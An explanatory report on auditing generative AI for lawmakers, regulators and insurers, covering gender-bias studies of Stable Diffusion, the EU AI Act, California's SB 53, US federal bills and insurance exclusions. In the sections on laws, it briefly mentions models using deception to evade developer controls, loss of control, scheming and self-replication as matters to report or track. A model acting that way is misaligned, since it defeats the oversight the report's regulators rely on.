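# Auditing generative AI for legislators, regulators and insurers: what an accessible capability audit would need

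## Who would read a capability audit, and what they would decide with it

A capability audit is a structured examination of what an AI system can do and where it fails, done for someone other than its developer. Audits have long been routine in financial accounting and worker safety, but they are recent in AI. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) traces the field to a 2014 article, *Auditing Algorithms*. Readers of a capability audit might include legislators, regulators and insurers. Most of them have never trained a model, and each group has different decisions to make.

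### Models, products and tests

A generative model is a program that produces new content, such as text, images, sound or code, in response to a request called a prompt. Developers train the model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until its output resembles a stock of examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. A text-to-image model turns a prompt such as "a photo of a surgeon" into a picture, and the same prompt gives a different picture each time the random starting number changes. A single picture is therefore weak evidence about the model, so testers generate hundreds or thousands and count the results.

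Most people use a model through a product. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, give the example of GPT-4, a model, and ChatGPT, a chatbot application that runs on it. The product adds an interface, and often filters or hidden instructions, any of which can change the output. Under recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, as given in *AI Act Documents*, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and become systems only with further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, which usually count as systems because they usually have an interface. Laws such as the AI Act set separate obligations for providers of models and providers of systems. Older definitions, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), fit today's models badly.

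An evaluation is any single test of a model or system. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed questions or tasks, so that scores are comparable across models. In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail. This is a good way to find the worst it can do, but measuring how often that happens requires a performance evaluation, which is a non-adversarial test under the conditions of real use. An audit usually draws on several evaluations and adds a judgement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can trust the stated information or know that the organisation meets a standard.

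An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs, as a customer does, while one with white-box access can also inspect the weights and internal workings. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of the leading models had only black-box access. Sources also define "third-party" auditors differently. Farley and Lansang use the term only for people who test a system without its owner's knowledge or approval, and call a hired outsider an "external" auditor. Brundage and colleagues use it for any independent assessor, and the audits they want depend on the developer granting access.

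### One finding, four decisions

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used four successive versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators whose weights anyone can download, to make 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. The prompts used five gender-neutral phrasings. A face-analysis program labelled each picture as a man or a woman, and 76.4% were labelled as men. For scientists the share was 82 to 99%, depending on the version, although women hold 48% of the corresponding jobs in the United States. The labelling is a weakness, since one author checked only 50 pictures by hand, but that check agreed with the program on 48 of them, and errors at that rate could not produce an imbalance this large.

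An engineer would read this as a fault report and decide what to repair. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, carried out such a repair on an older version, Stable Diffusion v1-4. They found the prompts that did worst, then trained the model further on a small set of pictures from another generator, DALL-E 3, which they had deliberately asked for both men and women. The ratio of men to women on the prompts of interest fell from 1.65 to 1.16, or from about 62% men to about 54% among pictures that clearly showed one or the other. The engineer would have to decide whether that is good enough, and would have reason to keep testing. Gupta and Brown found that the share of men shifted with the phrasing of the prompt, and shifted more in the newest version than in the oldest, so a repair that works for "a photo of a scientist" may not work for "a headshot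 of a scientist".

A legislator has to decide whether to legislate and how. That depends partly on whether the problem will go away by itself. Across Gupta and Brown's four versions, the share of men went from 77.0% to 77.3%, then 81.0%, then 70.1%, which is weak support for waiting for better models. The decision also depends on how general the problem is, and the studies disagree about this. The six models in *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) all drew nurses only as women and surgeons mostly as men, yet one of them, FLUX.1-dev, skewed female in most roles. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), with 50 pictures for each of 30 professions, no model did clearly better than the others, and teachers were mostly women. Three of Gupta and Brown's four versions drew teachers as men 76 to 83% of the time. Differences in models and prompts may explain the disagreement,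 but a legislator who read only one of these studies could draw a firm but wrong conclusion about teachers.

Gupta and Brown compare the models' pictures with two yardsticks for the right share, an even split and the actual workforce. The two nearly coincide for scientists but differ widely for firefighters. The models drew men in 94 to 100% of firefighter pictures, which is close to the American workforce (92% men) but far from an even split. More testing cannot settle which yardstick the law should use. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that legislators may have to define, case by case, which impacts count.

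A regulator decides whether a firm complies with an existing rule and, if it does not, what to order. The easiest case is a false claim. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, separates tests of a developer's own claims from tests against independent criteria. Tests of claims are well suited to yes-or-no findings, and consumer protection law often provides a remedy. If a firm advertised that its generator showed every profession in equal numbers, the figures for scientists would be enough to contradict it. Without such a claim, the regulator needs to know where people use the pictures, because NTIA says that what counts as problematic discrimination depends on the law and norms of the domain, such as housing, employment or finance. The same pictures of scientists could raise a serious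 legal question in a recruiter's advertisements but none in a greetings-card app.

Ordering a repair is also difficult because the repair can change where a model is most likely to fail. After the repair by Sagar and colleagues, the combination most prone to failure changed from an artist in a research centre to a scientist in a corporate office. A firm ordered to fix only the failures involving artists could have complied fully without addressing those involving scientists.

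For an insurer, a loss occurs when, say, a client uses the generator for job advertisements and has to pay to settle a discrimination complaint. The insurer decides whether to cover or exclude that risk and, if it covers it, at what price and up to what limit. The price depends on how often losses occur and how large they are. The 76.4% figure does not measure how often losses occur, because it gives equal weight to 20 occupations and five phrasings, a mix that no real customer is likely to use, and because it counts pictures, very few of which would ever lead to a claim. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to use audit results to set premiums, terms and exclusions, and to offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. They also note that some insurers already exclude harms from AI because they find the risks too poorly characterised.

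### The claim that one tool could serve them all

The repair by Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake of Arizona State University supports a broader proposal. They write in their introduction that policymakers, legislators and insurers all need "an accessible method to audit the capabilities" of large models. They say these groups and engineers mainly need the same thing, an efficient tool that automatically explores the failure landscape, which is a map of which combinations of input features make a model fail, which do not, and which remain untested. Their own tool learns by trial and error which changes to an input cause failures.

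Sagar and colleagues assume this need and cite no study of legislators or insurers to support it. Participants in their image experiments scored pictures for bias and quality. The results cover how many failures the program finds and how far retraining reduces them. Nobody used the map to draft a rule or price a contract. Sagar and colleagues do acknowledge that engineers and legislative bodies have different needs, and partly for that reason they offer several modes of search, some broad and some close-up.

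The claim has some merit, because all four readers would want to know that the generator goes wrong on scientists, and none of them can try every combination of words by hand. But the program needs a definition of failure before it can start. In the paper, a model fails when its output scores worse than the output a person specified, by more than a set tolerance. An engineer can choose both the specification and the tolerance, but a regulator has to take them from the law, and an insurer from the kinds of claim that a contract would cover. The same program will therefore find different failures depending on whose definition it uses.

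Brundage and colleagues raise a related objection, that a single kind of audit would be too weak for the demanding uses or too burdensome for the light ones. Some people want an audit to reduce their own uncertainty before a private decision, while others want it to support enforcement or to make a commitment credible to parties who do not trust each other. This too is an argument, drawn largely from other industries, and it concerns the safety practices of whole companies. It is a stronger objection to a shared audit than to a shared tool, which could be one component of several different audits. It remains unclear whether a map of failures is what these readers lack.

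### Four meanings of "accessible"

"Accessible" in the 2024 claim could mean that people without technical training can read the result. NTIA favours standard formats that readers can easily absorb and act on. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to a company's board and a standard summary of scope, level of assurance and conclusions to the public. Sagar and colleagues display failures in a three-dimensional plot, where clicking on a point brings up sample failures. A legislator could follow the samples, but the plot's numerical summary, a Wasserstein barycentre (a kind of average position for a cluster of failures), is for specialists.

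"Accessible" could also mean that the reader can run the test without writing code, which is much harder to provide. Somebody has to program the test, decide how to score the output and choose which words the search may vary. In the test on Stable Diffusion, those words were three personal attributes, three professions and three places, which gave 27 combinations. If nurses were not on the list, the search could not have found a bias that shows up only for nurses.

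Or it could mean that an outsider can test without the developer's consent. Gupta and Brown needed no permission because they worked with models that anyone can download. Companies can cut off researchers who study commercial systems. Farley and Lansang report that in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its advertising system, saying they had broken its terms of service. They also describe US computer-misuse law as unsettled enough to deter others. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which are conditional legal protections for testers who act in good faith. When the target is an image generator, a search like that of Sagar and colleagues needs only prompts and pictures, so the obstacle is more legal and contractual than technical. Repairing a model by retraining it, however, requires the weights or the developer's help.

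The last sense of "accessible" is affordable. Gupta and Brown needed only one consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory to run all four Stable Diffusion versions. But Brundage and colleagues expect costs to rise with the level of assurance, because auditors take less on trust and check more for themselves. Farley and Lansang note that Amazon can afford teams of internal auditors and smaller firms cannot.

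A method can have some of these qualities and lack others. Gupta and Brown's study was cheap and needed no consent, but it took programming to run and takes some statistics to understand. Readers also differ in the access they can get. A regulator may have the power to compel it, and an insurer can ask for it before signing a contract. A legislator's staff will often depend on what outsiders were free to test and able to explain.

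### Auditing the provider, the model and the application

Mökander and colleagues split the audit of generative AI into three layers, each with its own object, access and audience.

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access | Who receives or uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The provider's procedures, lines of responsibility and quality management | The deepest: documents, facilities, staff, sometimes training data | The provider's directors, in full; regulators and application builders, in separate reports |
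| Model audit | Performance, information security, robustness and training data, before anyone adapts the model | The model and its training data | The provider's engineers; firms that build on the model |
| Application audit | Whether the product's purpose is lawful, and its effects on users before and after launch | Usually an ordinary interface, sometimes input data | The public, and through it anyone who needs to judge the product |

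Engineers benefit most from audits of the model layer. Regulators need audits of the governance layer to check the provider's duties, and of the application layer to check compliance in a particular trade. Mökander and colleagues place checks against fixed rules at the application layer and prefer open-ended searches for risk when auditing the provider and the model. Legislators, who must define the harms that matter, can learn most from published application audits. Mökander and colleagues don't assign a layer to insurers, whose needs depend on the client. An insurer of the developer would examine the provider and the model, while an insurer of a recruiter that uses the generator would start with the application.

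The finding about scientists fits this scheme awkwardly. Gupta and Brown tested models, as did Sagar and colleagues, but Mökander and colleagues hold that discrimination is best judged in applications, because what is unjust depends on context and jurisdiction; a model audit can trace a bias to the training data and do little more. An explorer that needs only inputs and outputs could in principle also test a finished product, including its filters and hidden instructions, and the finished product is what regulators and many insurers have to decide about.

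Several kinds of evidence bear on whether one explorer could serve all these readers. Statutes and supervisors' guidance show what an audit must contain to count in law, and underwriting practice shows which facts lead insurers to change a price or add an exclusion. Interviews record what readers believe they need, and user trials can check those beliefs against behaviour. Machine experiments measure how many failures a search finds for a given effort. Statistics can establish when that count can be converted into a failure rate, the share of real uses in which the system fails. Only the record of outside audits of working systems can show whether anybody changed a product, a rule or a contract afterwards.

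## What laws and supervisors ask an audit to show

Sagar and colleagues asserted that legislators and regulators need a way to audit a model's capabilities. Legal texts are one place to check this claim. If a law requires a company to produce a test report, legislators presumably thought the report was worth the company's money. If it also lets officials run the test themselves, legislators presumably expected the company's report to fall short sometimes. Such provisions are fair evidence of what lawmakers think they need but poor evidence of what they use, because a required report may go unread.

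Most of the recent law on testing concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and very large harms. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's frontier law starts at 10²⁶. Stable Diffusion, the image generator that drew most scientists as men, took a small fraction of either amount, so these testing rules don't cover it. A regulator worried about pictures in job advertisements would have to rely on ordinary discrimination and consumer law, which gives little guidance on how to test a model.

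### The European Union: documents first, then a power to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Annex XI adds a technical file containing the evaluation results, the criteria and metrics behind them, the method for identifying the model's limitations, and a description of any red teaming. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask for the file, but the public has no right to see it.

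Article 55 does not require an outside tester, but the Code of Practice of July 2025 comes closer. The code is voluntary. Providers that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply, while others must show compliance some other way. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory has to assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception suggests that the drafters doubted there were enough evaluators.

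The signatory then sends the AI Office a report with its results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It publishes only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Commission can demand further documents from a provider under Article 91. If those are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission may request access through an API, the interface that programs use to query a model, or through other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Depending on the result, the Commission can require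 the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Under the Act's original timetable, these enforcement powers were to start on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began.

Direct testing is therefore the second step in checking compliance, used when the paperwork leaves a question open. An automated explorer like the one Sagar and colleagues built could help at either step. A provider could use one for its adversarial testing, and the AI Office could run one through an API. But scoring whether a model gives real help to someone planning an attack is much harder than scoring whether a picture shows a man or a woman.

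### California: published plans and a ban on false statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, or SB 53, relies more on publication. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though they may lawfully report that none were. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

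Officials see somewhat more than the public. Developers report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the risks they find in using their own models internally. From 2027 the Legislature is to receive a yearly report that aggregates and anonymises the incidents, so legislators will be able to see roughly what kinds of thing went wrong but not whose model was involved.

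Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing such laws, explain SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may entrench policies that do not work if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by having companies disclose what they do and government bodies check. The guide also calls for a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem in California, which suggests that checking is less developed than disclosure. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers.

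The ban on false statements fits an audit that tests the developer's own claims, the kind NTIA thought best suited to yes-or-no findings. But SB 53 has no counterpart to Article 92, so a state official who doubted a published claim would have to rely on incident reports, whistleblowers, a legal investigation, or tests that any customer could run.

Other American states have taken a similar approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), describes laws in California, New York and Illinois built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds an emerging consensus on publishing and implementing such frameworks.

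How a law defines an incident affects what a legislature can learn. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the Californian and New York laws with a federal draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act. The state definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm in some cases where the federal draft does not. They also cover a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, which the draft leaves out. Congress might therefore learn of near misses that California's legislature would not, but not of some deception that the state law covers.

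### Washington: an agreement and three proposals

At the federal level, companies have so far made only voluntary commitments. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

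The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. An auditor who starts work in December will have to use the company's criteria or bring their own, and the results from six companies may not be comparable. The standards will also concern internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its own conduct in check. That suggests what Mökander and colleagues call a governance audit, which would not examine what a model can do.

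*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reported in November that officials on the president's AI task force have also recommended easing liability so that companies will disclose more. Their worry seems reasonable, since a company that expects plaintiffs to quote its audit report has a reason to ask its auditor for a narrow one. But the more protection a company gets in return for disclosure, the less a bad result costs it.

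Congress has three proposals for binding rules, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three share a basic structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ on who does the testing and what happens as a result.

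Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would instead place government evaluators inside companies to test models before any use, even internal. Models would have to meet government standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's provisions would take 18 months to take effect, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem.

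| Text | What the developer must show | Who tests, and with what access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Evaluation of systemic risks, including adversarial testing; incidents; security | The provider, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the Code; the AI Office, by API or with source code | The AI Office; the public, in summary, where necessary |
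| California SB 53 | A risk framework, a risk summary for each new frontier model, incidents | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses | The public (framework and summary); state officials (incidents); the Legislature (yearly totals) |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, under standards due in January 2027 | Auditors whom the companies hire; access unclear | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Results of evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Department |
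| MONITOR Act | Enough to win approval before release | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | That the model meets government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Department; sponsors also promise more transparency |

The choice between private and government testers has been in dispute since the summer. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have overridden some state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, noted that these included new laws on third-party auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the state laws would lose their force at once, while the private market for audits would take years to set up. The revised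 bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, which removes much of this objection, but the audit market still has to be set up.

A review of another federal blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), argues that with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. The review also warns that a rule against releasing untested models can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with releases. This warning applies more strongly to the SAFE AI Act than to the other two, since its evaluators would do the testing themselves.

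The bills also focus on a narrow range of harms. The July text of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving a listed danger. An auditor using that definition looks for the worst harm a model can do. A thousand small failures, each affecting a different customer, would not count, although they might matter a good deal to an insurer.

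### How legislators find out what models can do

Legislators almost never test a model, and mostly learn about AI from people who have. Before he introduced the MONITOR Act, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had spent four years learning from experts, companies and researchers. He was not sure that everyone in Congress had done the same, and he still called himself "far from an expert".

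Hearings work much the same way at every level of government. In October 2026, AI insiders warned New York City's leaders about the technology and called for more oversight (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council*). Legislators can learn from a hearing that a problem exists and who is worried about it, but they cannot reliably learn how common it is, because witnesses choose their examples and legislators cannot rerun the tests. Many of the best-informed witnesses also work, or used to work, for the companies being discussed.

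In September 2026 ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders that legislators, like everyone else outside the companies, cannot really see what advanced models can do or whether their developers keep their own safety commitments. They asked for mandatory, independent audits. The signatories were campaigning for regulation, and the letter reports no survey of legislators. It treats capability and compliance with those commitments as separate questions, and checking compliance depends more on records than on tests.

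Legislatures can ask for more systematic evidence by commissioning reports. The clearest example of a commissioned report that influenced law is the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which the state's governor requested. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit it with first outlining the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53. The report was an expert synthesis and did not present new test results. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would go further. According to the text on congress.wiki, officials would run a testing programme and then submit a plan that summarises the results, including trends in capabilities and behaviours such as scheming and self-replication, and uses them to recommend standards and oversight. Another proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the Office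 of Rep. Whitesides.

These two bills come closest to the need that Sagar and colleagues had in mind, since both would use capability tests to inform later decisions about law. But they call for trends and analysis that others have prepared. Neither suggests that members of Congress or their staff want to explore a model's failures themselves.

Public audit offices are the other main source. They examine how government bodies spend money and carry out their duties, and usually report to the legislature. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* in 2021. Its four parts cover governance, data, performance and monitoring, and each sets out practices an agency should follow, questions for an auditor to ask and procedures for checking the answers. Under performance, for example, the auditor checks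 whether the agency has documented the system's components, chosen metrics and measured both the components and the whole system against them. Under monitoring, the auditor asks whether the agency has monitored the system since launch and whether it should still be in use.

The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom first issued *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* in 2020. The guide covers a project's purpose, its data, the model's development and its use in production. It recommends that auditors understand common programming languages and be able to work with the model and its data, so that they can check results themselves. It also warns that developers often concentrate on improving a numerical score and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness, which an auditor who looked only at the score would also miss.

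An audit that followed either guide would produce a result that a legislator could use, because audit offices are practised at reporting technical findings to non-specialists. But these offices usually audit systems that public bodies run, such as a program for selecting tax returns to inspect. Both guides were also written before chatbots came into wide use, mainly for systems whose output can be checked against a single correct answer. An audit office usually cannot examine a private developer's model unless a law gives it that power. FedScoop reported that the Great American AI Act draft would have done so in one respect, by having the GAO evaluate the security that protects model weights. Congress would have learned how easily someone could steal a model, but not how the model behaves.

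### Insurance supervisors, with the insurer as the party audited

Insurance supervisors treat insurers as the subject of an examination rather than as readers of someone else's audit. State insurance departments want to know whether an insurer's own AI sets unfair premiums, wrongly refuses claims or threatens the insurer's finances.

The main text is *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023), a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the state supervisors. Each state's insurance department can issue it. The bulletin starts with a standard for results. Insurers' decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", whatever tools they use to make them.

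Most of the rest concerns procedure. The bulletin tells insurers to maintain a written AI programme that covers governance, risk controls and internal audit, and to put senior managers who answer to the board in charge of it. It only "encourages" testing for errors and bias, although the written programme should address validation and retesting. Its examples of validation are comparing a model's performance before and after launch and comparing the model's output with expert review. An insurer can match its controls to its own assessment of the risk.

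If a supplier built the system, the insurer should consider contract terms that let it audit the supplier or receive audit reports, "where appropriate and available". In an investigation, the department can ask for the insurer's written programme, evidence that the insurer follows it, and information about any particular model and its outcomes.

The NAIC has drafted a set of questionnaires, originally called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to help examiners do this consistently. An early draft, *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluations*, has four exhibits.

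In Exhibit A, the insurer reports how many AI models it uses in each area of business, such as marketing, underwriting or claims, and how many of them affect consumers or have a material effect on its finances. For each area, it also reports how many models it introduced in the past year, how many it plans to introduce in the next six months, and how many complaints resulted from AI. An examiner might not go beyond Exhibit A if the insurer uses little AI.

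The complaint count has no denominator, so it doesn't measure the rate of failure. Forty complaints could come from a thousand decisions or from ten million. The count also depends on whether the insurer can tell that AI was involved, so a company with good records may look worse than one with bad records.

Exhibit B covers governance, as a narrative or a checklist. The insurer explains who oversees its AI, how it tests systems it built or bought, and how it sets the frequency of bias and accuracy tests and the thresholds for acceptable performance. It also has to explain how it verifies that a human reviewer contributes meaningfully to decisions instead of just approving what the system proposes.

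Exhibit C covers individual high-risk models. For each one, the insurer gives the type, supplier, uses, limitations, test results and date of the last test, along with any regulatory action over it. The date lets an examiner see whether the model has changed since the test. But the insurer decides which models are high-risk. The examiner can ask how it decided, and probably should, because a company that rates every model as low-risk will have little to report.

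Exhibit D lists the kinds of data that go into the models, including driving behaviour, medical information, education, aerial imagery and social media. For each kind, the insurer reports whether the data comes from its own records or an outside supplier. A supervisor can use the exhibit to spot data that may stand in for race or another protected characteristic.

No exhibit in the NAIC's AI evaluation tool has the examiner send an input to a model. Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* that Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, described the aim as understanding "what it is that companies are doing and what controls are in place". States could choose whether to use the tool, but Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that industry trade groups still criticised the project heavily.

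Twelve states took part in the pilot during 2026. Some asked the questions in formal examinations, and others used separate surveys or data requests, according to the minutes of a June meeting (NAIC, 2026). The minutes also list planned revisions, including tighter definitions and clearer wording on what counts as material. By August the NAIC had renamed the document the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a change meant to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. The supplement is not a certification, a rating or a new law.

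In August, the NAIC planned to publish version 5.0 for comment in September, follow it with version 6.0, and vote on version 7.0 at its fall meeting. It did publish version 5.0, in which it still presents the exhibits as a supplement to existing examinations. It is unclear whether the regulators adopted the final version at the fall meeting.

A parallel NAIC project deals with suppliers. PYMNTS reports that a proposed framework for outside data and models in property and casualty insurance could require suppliers to document a model's purpose, limitations, validation and performance, and that regulators could also ask for fairness tests and change logs. The insurer would remain responsible for validating and monitoring what it buys. Validation and monitoring will be hard for an insurer that has built a claims assistant on a general-purpose model and has only black-box access to it.

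### Documents or direct tests

Going by these texts, regulators mainly need documents and evidence of control. Insurance supervisors ask for policies, inventories and the insurer's own test results. California asks for frameworks and summaries, and the White House Accord calls for internal controls. The AI Office starts with a technical file. The SAFE AI Act is the proposal with the most direct testing, but even there a sponsor, Rep. Maloy, argues for it in terms of records. Companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework", Maloy said in the press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

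There are good reasons to ask for records rather than tests, besides a shortage of engineers. Many laws require a company to do something, such as assess a risk, keep a record or report an incident. For those duties, records are direct evidence of compliance and a test of the model is irrelevant. Records also stay useful for longer. A test result may mean little after the next update, but a company that released a model without a required assessment has broken its duty whatever the next version does. A test also cannot show who knew about a fault or what they did about it, which a regulator often needs to establish before imposing a penalty.

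Documents are much weaker evidence where the law sets a standard for outcomes. Suppose an insurer used an image generator in its recruitment advertising, and the generator drew scientists as men at least 82% of the time, as all of Gupta and Brown's versions did. The insurer could have a written programme, a responsible manager, a schedule of bias tests and a human reviewer, and could answer every question in Exhibit B truthfully. If its bias tests never included scientists, nothing in the file would reveal the problem. An examiner with a few hundred prompts would probably find it in a day. The examiner would then need the documents again to find out where the insurer had used the pictures.

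Direct tests also matter more as the regulator's decision becomes more drastic. A regulator can fine a company for failing to publish a framework without knowing anything about the model, but it needs to know about the model to keep it off the market. All three congressional proposals that would give the government this power include some system of evaluation. Similarly, under the AI Act, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk after an evaluation under Article 92 has given it grounds for concern.

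Regulators mostly ask for documents, but documents alone are not enough. Most of the evidence fits an arrangement in which regulators routinely demand records and have the power to test when the records are doubtful or the stakes are high. They would want an automated explorer mostly for that testing. None of these texts requires a failure landscape by name. The nearest equivalents are the AI Act's duty of adversarial testing and Annex XI's method for identifying limitations, and a provider could satisfy both without mapping which combinations of inputs it had left untested.

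Statutes and questionnaires cannot show how much regulators rely on either kind of evidence. It is impossible to tell from Article 92 how often the AI Office will use its power, or from Exhibit C whether an examiner who read it changed the course of an examination. The insurance pilot included a survey of participating companies, which may show how much work the questions caused but is less likely to show what supervisors did with the answers. California's first report on incidents is due in 2027, and the next amendments to SB 53 may show whether legislators used it.

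## What insurers need in order to accept and price the risk

Supervisors examine insurers' own use of AI, but insurers also take on the AI risks of the businesses they cover, often without having decided to. Most commercial insurance policies do not mention AI. If a recruiter's AI-generated advertisements lead to a discrimination claim, and the recruiter's policy covers such claims without excluding AI, the insurer probably has to pay. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), coverage lawyers call this exposure "silent AI".

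With silent cover, the insurer has charged nothing for the AI risk and cannot easily tell how much of that risk it holds, while the client may learn whether it is covered only when it makes a claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. It is the most detailed account of how insurers could price AI, but its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in how they do so.

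### Exclusions

Insurers faced a similar problem about twenty years ago, when ordinary property and liability contracts turned out to cover hacking losses that nobody had priced. They responded by adding exclusions and creating a separate market for cyber insurance. Lyons sees the same pattern repeating faster with AI.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages their property, or harms them in some other ways, such as through its advertising. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add ISO's generative AI exclusions to their policies. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only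 for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to cover for a firm's products and completed work.

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, is short and very broad. It defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", and it sets no minimum for how much the AI must have contributed to the injury. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. Under the broadest form, a later claim on that job could fall within the exclusion.

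It is hard to say how many businesses have lost cover. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filing records for these exclusions up to 31 July 2026, in 49 states and the District of Columbia, and 2,369 of them were already in force. There had been none in mid-2025. But a filing only allows an insurer to use a form in one state, and one insurer can file in many states for several kinds of insurance. The headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, wrongly presents this count as a number of policies. The article's list of insurers is better evidence of how far the idea has spread. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April.

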